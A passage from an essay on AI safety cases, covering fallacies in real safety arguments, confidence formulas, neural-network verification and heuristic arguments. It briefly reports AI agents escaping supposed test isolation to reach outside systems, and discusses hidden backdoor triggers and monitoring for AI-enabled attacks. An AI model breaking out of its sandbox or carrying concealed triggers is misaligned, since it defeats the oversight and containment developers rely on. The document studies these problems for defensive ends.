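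The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark, who later co-wrote *Provably safe systems*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument, which used the Earth's survival as evidence that high-energy collisions are harmless. If such collisions had destroyed 999 planets out of 1,000, the inhabitants of the last one would still see a perfect safety record. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument using estimates of when planets formed, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The original conclusion held, as most of Hilbert's theorems did, but the experts who relied on the original argument had no way of knowing that it would.

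### Errors in real safety cases

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for faulty reasoning in three published safety cases. The cases covered reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, storing radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation, and managing Europe's airspace as a single system. Two of the researchers read each case separately and then agreed on which of their objections were valid.

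| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Different fallacies in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft spacing | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Single airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The aircraft-spacing case included four premises for the claim that the design of the pilots' training was valid, but three of them established only that somebody had specified parts of the training. The single-airspace case rested its claim that the whole airspace was safe on the safety of each region, but did not cover handovers of aircraft between controllers in adjacent regions.

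The small overlap between the reviewers is more worrying than the number of fallacies. In the aircraft-spacing case, they agreed on only four fallacies. All four were uses of irrelevant reasons, and nearly every example of that type came from one inference that the document repeated. Reviewer A stopped marking the repetitions after a while, which explains some of the difference. But among the other types, A found ten fallacies and B found three, with none in common, so a third reviewer would probably have found more.

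These results do not show that the aircraft or the waste store was unsafe. The two airspace documents were preliminary, and the reviewers were not experts in air traffic or geology and expected to find fallacies. Both reviewers found the waste case the most convincing of the three, so well-argued cases are possible. A decision-maker should still be wary of a case that only one person has checked.

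In a more serious example, a flawed safety case contributed to the deaths of all 14 people aboard a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written the safety case, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

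Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk, and that the Ministry could then have prevented the accident. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* adds that earlier incidents should have been a warning. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that Haddon-Cave also found problems in many of the Ministry's other safety cases.

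The people who worked on the safety case assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In the formula's terms, they took P(*X* | not *A*) to be so low that the quality of the argument hardly mattered. But a clean record proves as little here as it did for the driverless car, because a fleet that averages one catastrophic fire every 20 years has about a 22% chance of going 30 years without one.

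The Nimrod safety case is evidence against careless arguments more than against careful ones, because the people who prepared it treated the work as a paperwork exercise, the danger Leveson warned about. It also shows that carelessness is hard to detect from outside. The case had a large budget, experienced engineers and an independent adviser, and a decision-maker might reasonably have taken these as signs of care.

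AI developers had a similar experience in 2026, when they discovered more than once that agents they had assumed were isolated in a test environment had reached outside systems, as in the attack on Hugging Face. An author states a premise like "The agent cannot reach the internet" in one line, and a reviewer accepts it because it seems to be a plain fact about the equipment. Many conclusions also depend on such a premise. If the isolation fails, every test that relied on it for safety was more dangerous than the developers thought.

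These incidents do not provide an error rate, because nobody has published how many other claims of isolation were true. The wider record of informal safety arguments has the same problem, because investigators study the conspicuous failures and few people check the arguments that seemed to work.

### Putting a number on confidence

Several researchers have proposed ways to calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves. An analyst rates each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the ratings into a score for the top claim. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, NASA report 2016, journal article 2017) examined twelve of these methods. Most of the proposals relied mainly on an illustrative example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway altered the examples slightly and got implausible answers from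 nine of the methods. For the other three, they had no example they could reproduce and adapt.

In one test, Graydon and Holloway applied the method to a top claim that engineers had eliminated or sufficiently reduced all 21 of a system's hazards. With good evidence for every hazard, the claim scored 0.80 out of 1. They then changed the evidence for one hazard so that it pointed strongly to failure. A single uncontrolled hazard makes the claim false, so the score should have collapsed, but it fell only to 0.77. When they next listed 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, the score fell to 0.08, even though the system and the evidence were unchanged.

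Another method gave 90% confidence that a system was safe when the analyst was 99.9% sure that the list of hazards was complete, and 86% when the analyst was only 0.1% sure. A third method used a questionnaire to rate the engineers who had listed the hazards. It asked only whether there was information on their competence, so two engineers with a long, well-documented history of incompetence could be rated very highly.

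Graydon and Holloway accept that these may be extreme cases and that a method might still be better than unaided judgement on average, but they want experiments or historical studies to confirm it. They also warn that a precise number may persuade people more than a verbal judgement supported by equally little evidence.

One of the proposals included an experiment with 31 master's students. When a student assessed the same step of an argument twice, the two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1 category on a five-point scale. A formula that takes these ratings as inputs cannot remove the inconsistency.

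Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, apply Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. They examine one part of it, the claim that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This depends on three sub-claims:

1. Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
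2. Staff revise the safety case within five more days.
3. They take the model offline within one day after that.

Barrett and colleagues give the evidence for these sub-claims illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. Four side-claims, which justify the steps of the argument, add further doubts. If all seven parts are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives about 20% confidence in the seven-day claim. A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead, but they total more than 100%, so this method does not guarantee any confidence in the claim.

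For 95% confidence overall, each of the seven parts would need a probability of about 99.3% under either method. This is another case of the chain-length problem, and the seven parts make up only a small part of a much larger safety case. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach probabilities this high, especially for claims about the future.

The calculation may be too pessimistic, because the same team and budget might support all three tasks, and the sub-claims would then tend to succeed or fail together. The method also penalises thoroughness, because every additional claim that is less than certain lowers the result. An author who deletes a side-claim held with 90% confidence raises the calculated confidence by a ninth without making anything safer. Bloomfield and Rushby allow analysts to correct for this by adjusting the figures by hand, but then the result depends on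 the analyst's judgement again.

Barrett and colleagues suggest estimating the probability of each claim with a version of the Delphi method, a procedure for pooling expert opinion, in which language models replace the experts. Other people could then repeat the estimate and read the reasoning. But as Graydon and Holloway point out, a method that always returns "medium" is perfectly repeatable and measures nothing. Models with similar training may also make the same mistakes, so agreement among them would be weak evidence.

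New kinds of attack are a further difficulty. Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the developer plans to watch for them after release, which is why it makes the seven-day claim. Assurance 2.0 requires an assessment of any remaining doubt about the monitoring, but the size of the risk depends on what an unknown attack could do, which the developer cannot assess in advance. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on society's ability to withstand an attack, but this would also need an argument.

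Barrett and colleagues conclude that the process of assigning probabilities is more useful than the resulting number, because it forces people to look for doubts and decide which to investigate first. Bloomfield and Rushby had advised caution with absolute figures and recommended using them mainly for less critical systems. Their 2025 paper, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, proposes a new method that they describe as "simple, systematic and sound". Sound rules for combining probabilities would answer some of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, but analysts would still have to supply accurate probabilities.

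### Keeping score

Barrett and colleagues explain confidence using the example of a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of sunshine have been wrong one time in 20, listeners can be 95% confident in the next one. The 95% comes from a record of past forecasts, but safety arguments have no such record. Compiling one would do more to settle the dispute than proposing another formula would.

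Developers could register each argument before the outcome is known, with a probability for each premise and for the conclusion. The claims should be checkable within months, such as "no agent will leave this container during the next 200 tests" or "outside testers will not get past this safeguard in 30 days". An independent group should then score the premises as well as the conclusions. The Nimrod flew for years with a dangerous flaw, and a score based only on accidents would have rated it safe until the accident in 2006.

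Suppose the record contained 300 claims that their authors held with 99% confidence. If that confidence were well calibrated, about three would fail. If 30 failed, careful authors would be badly overconfident, and decision-makers should treat their 99% as 90%. Confirming a failure rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 claims without a failure, and no record could directly confirm a claim of one in a million. But the record is only needed to estimate P(not *A*), which is probably large enough to show up in a few hundred cases.

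A second experiment could measure how much review helps. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials in which students and professional engineers would mark the fallacious arguments in a set, to test whether a list of common fallacies made them more accurate. Researchers could run similar trials on AI safety cases with serious flaws planted in them. If one argument in ten starts with a fatal flaw, and reviewers catch 80% of these and reject nothing else, about 2% of the arguments that pass are still flawed, compared with about 7% if reviewers catch only 30%. Reviewers would probably catch fewer flaws in real safety cases, because planted flaws are ones that somebody has already thought of.

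Graydon and Holloway note that a historical record is hard to build because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential. OpenAI plans to produce dissent reports for its training runs, each with a separate estimate of the risk. These reports would be useful data if the company published them and somebody later compared the estimates with what happened.

If independently reviewed arguments failed less than once in 100 cases, people could reasonably rely on them for decisions whose worst outcome was survivable and correctable. If they failed one time in five, as the 2026 isolation failures might lead one to fear, a developer would need proof or a separate safeguard even for fairly modest claims. Neither failure rate would be enough to estimate P(*X* | not *A*) for an AGI. A hundred failed arguments about weaker systems might all be harmless because those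 systems could not exploit the mistakes, but a more capable system might.

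## Whether proof can reach large neural networks

A proof about the AI system itself would reduce our reliance on informal arguments, which can fail even when they are careful. Some critics think such a proof is mathematically impossible for any system general enough to be an AGI. Others think proofs may exist for large neural networks but would be far too long for anyone to find.

### Rice's theorem

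In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved a theorem about properties that depend only on what a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

A checker that could always tell whether a program will ever send a forbidden message could also tell whether any given program finishes. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M with its messages blocked, then sends the forbidden message if M finishes. Checking the new program would therefore tell us whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program (the halting problem is undecidable), so no such checker can exist.

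The theorem still allows a proof that a particular program is safe, as with the memory-cell program. It also allows a checker that is never wrong but sometimes returns "don't know". It doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as its length.

A single pass through an ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of arithmetic operations, so it always finishes. In principle, one could try every possible input, but there are too many. An AI agent that runs a network in a loop and stores its own notes is more like the programs Rice's theorem covers, although its memory is still finite.

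### A question that a safe system cannot answer

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at the same time. They define a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

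The simplest version of the proof concerns a system A that judges whether programs always finish. Let G be a program that runs A on G itself. If A outputs that G always finishes, G runs for ever. Otherwise, G stops at once. If A is safe, it cannot output that G always finishes, because G would then run for ever. G therefore stops. Anyone who trusts that A is safe can prove this in a few lines, but A cannot give the correct answer.

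The problem remains when time limits or probabilities are introduced. For any limit of T steps, there is a program that provably runs for longer than T, but a safe A cannot give that answer without running for nearly T steps itself. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that give probabilities with an error of up to 0.25. For any such system that always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99%, but for which the system gives no answer.

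This theorem assumes that the AI is safe and that people accept this, so it is not an obstacle to proving an AI safe. It shows only that such an AI cannot answer every question people can answer. Most designers would accept a system that said "don't know" about G, and a different AI could answer that question. The definition of safety is also narrow, because a system that never makes a false claim can still do harm. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their definitions are strict and that a safe system could still solve a vast number of useful problems.

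### The claim that lasting safety is unverifiable

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a June 2026 preprint by Gumbau Mezquita, makes a stronger claim about systems that rewrite themselves. It represents a safety property as a set of acceptable functions, and self-modification as a rule Φ that turns each program into its successor. Its theorem assumes that what the successor computes depends only on what the original program computed, that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never gives any output counts as unsafe and has an unsafe successor.

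Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, and he considers such a system narrow AI rather than AGI.

The theorem is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. Let "safe" mean that a program answers every input, and let the answers be whole numbers from 0 upwards. If a program answers 0 to the input 0, Φ gives it a successor that never answers anything. Otherwise, Φ gives it a successor that adds one to each of the program's answers. This rule meets the theorem's conditions because a program that always answers 0 is safe, but its successor is not.

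In another example, a program always answers 1, its successor always answers 2, the next always answers 3, and so on. The system computes something new after every revision, but a short proof by induction shows that it stays safe forever. If someone has already proved that an unfamiliar program is safe, running it on the input 0 is enough to determine whether its successor will be safe too. The theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, including those whose present safety is unknown.

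Another theorem in the preprint shows that a checker observing only a finite sample of a system's behaviour can miss a violation just outside the sample. This limits testing, but not a proof based on the code, such as the memory-cell proof.

The preprint also considers finite hardware. An algorithm can check a property of one fixed finite system, though this may take impossibly long. No algorithm can do so for every possible finite system. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that limiting how a system modifies itself can avoid the theorem about self-modification, though this somewhat reduces the system's ability to improve. He also accepts that his results do not show that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

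Omohundro responds well to arguments from the halting problem by pointing out that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software. They can design systems to be provably safe, for example by using only loops that clearly end. His reply is most convincing for the conventional software and hardware around an AI, which he has described as his focus. It is harder to apply to a neural network, because training sets the weights and doesn't normally select for ones that make proofs easy.

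### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

Researchers who verify neural networks usually try to prove robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Let *x* be an image the network classifies correctly, and *x*′ any image whose pixel values each differ from those of *x* by at most ε. The network is robust at *x* if it gives every such *x*′ the same label as *x*. A proof of robustness at *x* covers only these nearby images, so it provides no assurance about unfamiliar ones.

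Verifiers calculate limits on the output for a whole range of inputs at once. Suppose an input *x* can be anywhere from −1 to 1, and two parts of a network each pass *x* on unchanged. The output is the first part minus the second, plus 0.5, so it is always 0.5. A crude verifier that treats the parts separately calculates that the output is between −1.5 and 2.5, so it cannot prove that the output is positive. If it divides the range of *x* into five equal pieces, it calculates that the output is between 0.1 and 0.9 for each piece, which proves that the output is always positive.

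Better verifiers track how the parts are related, but many networks contain units that switch on or off depending on the input. If the verifier cannot determine which state a unit will be in, it may have to check both. Thirty such units can produce about a billion combinations.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how well current tools do. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Its results on five of the tasks show how much the problems vary.

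| Task | Parameters in the network | Inputs that can vary | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Generating images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
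| Classifying larger photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators include networks with tens of millions of parameters, but only five inputs can vary. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change.

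Large language models are transformers, a type of network that is particularly hard to verify. The researchers who proposed the competition's two image-classifying transformers deliberately kept them small, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. The proofs only had to cover changes of at most one brightness step out of 255 to each pixel. Large language models have billions of parameters, and a useful safety property would have to cover far more than tiny changes to one input.

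The sentence-classification task includes recognising medical questions and questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that classifies the list, not the language model. Even for this small network, the winning verifier refuted more of the properties than it proved.

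In line with Omohundro's advice to design for verification, some neural networks have been trained in ways that make robustness easier to prove. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs, one such network labelled 83.5% of the images correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness to changes of two brightness steps for 66.0%. Another network, tested with changes of up to eight steps, labelled 57.2% correctly and was provably robust for 35.5%. Ordinary networks label well over 90% of these photographs correctly, so making a network verifiable currently reduces its accuracy considerably.

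Some of the verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the tool that came fourth, and one for the winner. They hope to eventually require a proof with each claim that a property holds, so that a separate program can check the proof.

### The cost of writing proofs

The best-known example of how much work a large proof takes is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the central program that controls what other programs can do). *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a machine-checked proof that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. The proof is about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including work on general tools, while designing and writing the kernel took about two.

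This comes to about half a working day per line of code. At that rate, verifying a million-line program would take about 2,300 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of the same kind to need only about six person-years of proof work, because they could reuse their tools and methods.

AI has since become much better at writing proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language whose verifier fills in many of the proof steps, but only 27% of those in Lean. Most of these problems were much smaller than an operating-system kernel.

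Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, described a more realistic example in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). With little human guidance, Claude translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. AI can also help to build verifiers. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 neural-network competition, using Claude Code, an AI programming tool, for two months. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it in the main track.

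These examples suggest that proofs about conventional software now take much less work, though a library or a set of short programs doesn't directly show how much work verifying seL4 would take today. The reduction may not extend to large neural networks. A programmer usually has a reason for each line of code, and a proof can follow those reasons. Training produces weights without any explanation of why they work, so an AI looking for a short proof would first have to find that explanation.

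### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether proofs about a network can be made shorter by understanding what algorithm its weights carry out, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. They trained 151 small one-layer transformers to pick the largest number in a short list, then tried 102 ways of proving a lower limit on the models' accuracy.

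In the main experiment, each list contained four numbers, and each number could take 64 values. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, such lists, so the researchers could run a model on all of them and calculate its exact accuracy, which averaged about 99.9%. This method needs no understanding of the model, but it quickly becomes impossible as the lists get longer, since there are about 10³⁶ lists of 20 numbers.

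The models worked in a fairly simple way, giving more weight to larger numbers and then copying the number with the most weight to the output. A proof can use this explanation to group many lists together and check only the worst case in each group. One such proof, which required computation that grew with the cube of the number of possible values, guaranteed an average accuracy of about 95%. Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, which fell to about 82% and then to less than 50% as the proofs got shorter.

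Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and that more accurate explanations led to tighter bounds on its performance. Trying to shorten a proof is therefore also a way to test an explanation. If the explanation doesn't help, it has probably left out something important.

The main obstacle was noise in the weights. An explanation describes the main pattern in each part of the network but leaves a small remainder with no apparent structure. Suppose 100 such remainders each raise or lower the output by 0.01. If their directions are unrelated, the total change is usually about 0.1. But a short proof that doesn't examine them individually must allow for all 100 pointing the same way, a total change of 1. If the correct answer scores 0.5 higher than any other, the model is almost certainly right, but the proof cannot guarantee that.

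In a larger network, errors from one layer pass into the next, so the worst-case error bounds grow with each layer. Calculating every remainder exactly would solve the problem but make the proof long again. This is a serious difficulty for proof even when people understand how a network works, because the noise may have no shorter description than the weights.

### Estimates that assume independence

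The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, hopes to avoid this difficulty by giving up the guarantee. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes studying heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by assuming that its parts are independent unless someone has shown a connection between them. In the example above, a heuristic argument would estimate the total change at about 0.1.

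For instance, the debate example used the 168 primes below 1,000, so a number chosen at random in this range has a 16.8% chance of being prime. If whether *n* is prime were independent of whether *n* + 2 is, there would be about 1,000 × 0.168², or 28, pairs of primes that differ by two, like 11 and 13.

But if *n* is odd, so is *n* + 2, and nearly all primes are odd. Of the 500 odd numbers below 1,000, 167 are prime, so the revised estimate is 500 × 0.334², or about 56. This is still too high because one of *n*, *n* + 2 and *n* + 4 is always a multiple of 3, which makes *n* and *n* + 2 less likely to both be prime. Allowing for this reduces the estimate to about 41, and allowing for multiples of 5 as well reduces it to about 39. The true number is 35.

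The first correction made the estimate worse, even though it was based on a fact. New information can overturn a heuristic argument, just as it can overturn an informal safety argument. But heuristic arguments follow rules, so two people who know of the same connections should get the same estimate. ARC hopes to find an algorithm that could make such estimates for neural networks.

### Surprise accounting

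ARC also needs a way to judge whether an explanation of a network is complete. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), Jacob Hilton proposes adding the surprise that remains after the explanation to the surprise within the explanation. An event with probability *p* has a surprise of −log₂ *p* bits, so correctly guessing ten coin tosses has a surprise of 10 bits.

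Suppose a network sorts 1,000 photographs into cats and dogs without a mistake. If we have no explanation and treat each answer as a coin toss, the surprise is 1,000 bits. Suppose someone then finds a unit that detects ear shape, and this explanation gives each correct answer a 99% probability, which reduces the surprise to about 14.5 bits. If a unit with suitable weights would arise by chance only once in 2⁴⁰ attempts, the explanation adds 40 bits, for a total of about 55.

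The second part prevents cheating. An explanation that listed the 1,000 correct answers would leave no surprise about them, but the list would contain 1,000 bits of unexplained coincidence. A good explanation has a low total, as this one does. But the score depends on what people treat as random at the start, so it is less objective than the length of a formal proof.

### Results so far

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate probabilities too small to measure by ordinary sampling. Their models were small transformers with up to four layers. One method used patterns in the models' internal activity to estimate how often a rare output would occur. It did better than ordinary sampling, but searching for inputs that cause the rare output did better still.

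In January 2026 ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest network that ARC's researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They had put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters without fully understanding it. Their standard for understanding is stricter than that of most interpretability research, but 432 parameters is still far from several billion, so this evidence gives little reason to expect heuristic arguments to work on large networks soon.

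### The connection nobody noticed

Critics can object that a heuristic argument is least reliable in the cases that matter most for safety. Suppose a model does something disastrous only when two internal conditions occur together, each of which occurs for one input in 100,000. Assuming the conditions are independent gives an estimated chance of disaster of one in 10 billion. But if the same rare phrase causes both, the actual chance is one in 100,000. Ten thousand random tests would have only about a 10% chance of finding the problem, while anyone who knew the phrase could cause the disaster at will.

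This mistake could not occur in a formal proof. If nobody had examined how the conditions were related, the proof would have to cover the case where they always occur together. The bounds it establishes are therefore often too weak to be useful, but an unnoticed connection between the conditions can't make them false.

ARC replies in part that a heuristic argument can be uncertain and still be better than testing, which also misses rare events. The estimate changes once someone notices the phrase. An explanation of the model's normal behaviour might also help detect problems during use, because an input that produced a familiar answer for an unfamiliar reason would stand out.

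ARC also replies, more ambitiously, that striking coincidences have reasons that people can check. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Neyman, 2025) discusses a precise version. A circuit that reversibly scrambles 30 bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves randomly, each of these inputs has about a one-in-1,000 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,000 such outputs should occur. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if there were none. ARC conjectures that every circuit with no such outputs has some structure that explains the coincidence, and that a fast algorithm could check the explanation without accepting explanations for more than a small fraction of random circuits.

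Nobody has proved this conjecture. Even if it is true, an explanation may exist that nobody can find, just as a short proof may. Surprise accounting also works best when there is something surprising to explain. A hidden trigger that has never been activated causes no strange behaviour in tests, so researchers would have to find it in the weights. The reply is therefore a good reason to study heuristic arguments, but not yet to rely on one where a single missed connection could be catastrophic.

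### A test that could settle the dispute

Researchers could compare the methods on networks with known dangers. One team would train networks of increasing size and secretly give some of them rare triggers for a forbidden output. It would choose the triggers and the range of inputs so that it knew how often the output should occur, and check this by running the smaller networks on every input.

A second team would receive the weights, the range of inputs and a fixed amount of computation. Before learning the answer, it would have to publish a proved upper limit on the probability and a heuristic estimate of it. A third team would use the same amount of computation to run tests and search for triggers. People who had not worked on the methods should design the triggers, since a team might otherwise prepare for the connections it expected to find.

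If the true probability were one in a million, a proved upper limit of one in 100,000 would be useful, but a limit of one in two would not. If useful limits remained practical to compute as networks grew from hundreds of parameters to billions, proof would have reached large neural networks, at least for that property. If the proved limits stopped being useful but the heuristic estimates stayed accurate and did not miss the hidden triggers, developers would have a better tool than testing but would still need other safeguards. If the third team kept finding triggers that the estimates had missed, the main objection to heuristic arguments would be right in practice. A network the size of ARC's, with 432 parameters, would be a sensible place to start.
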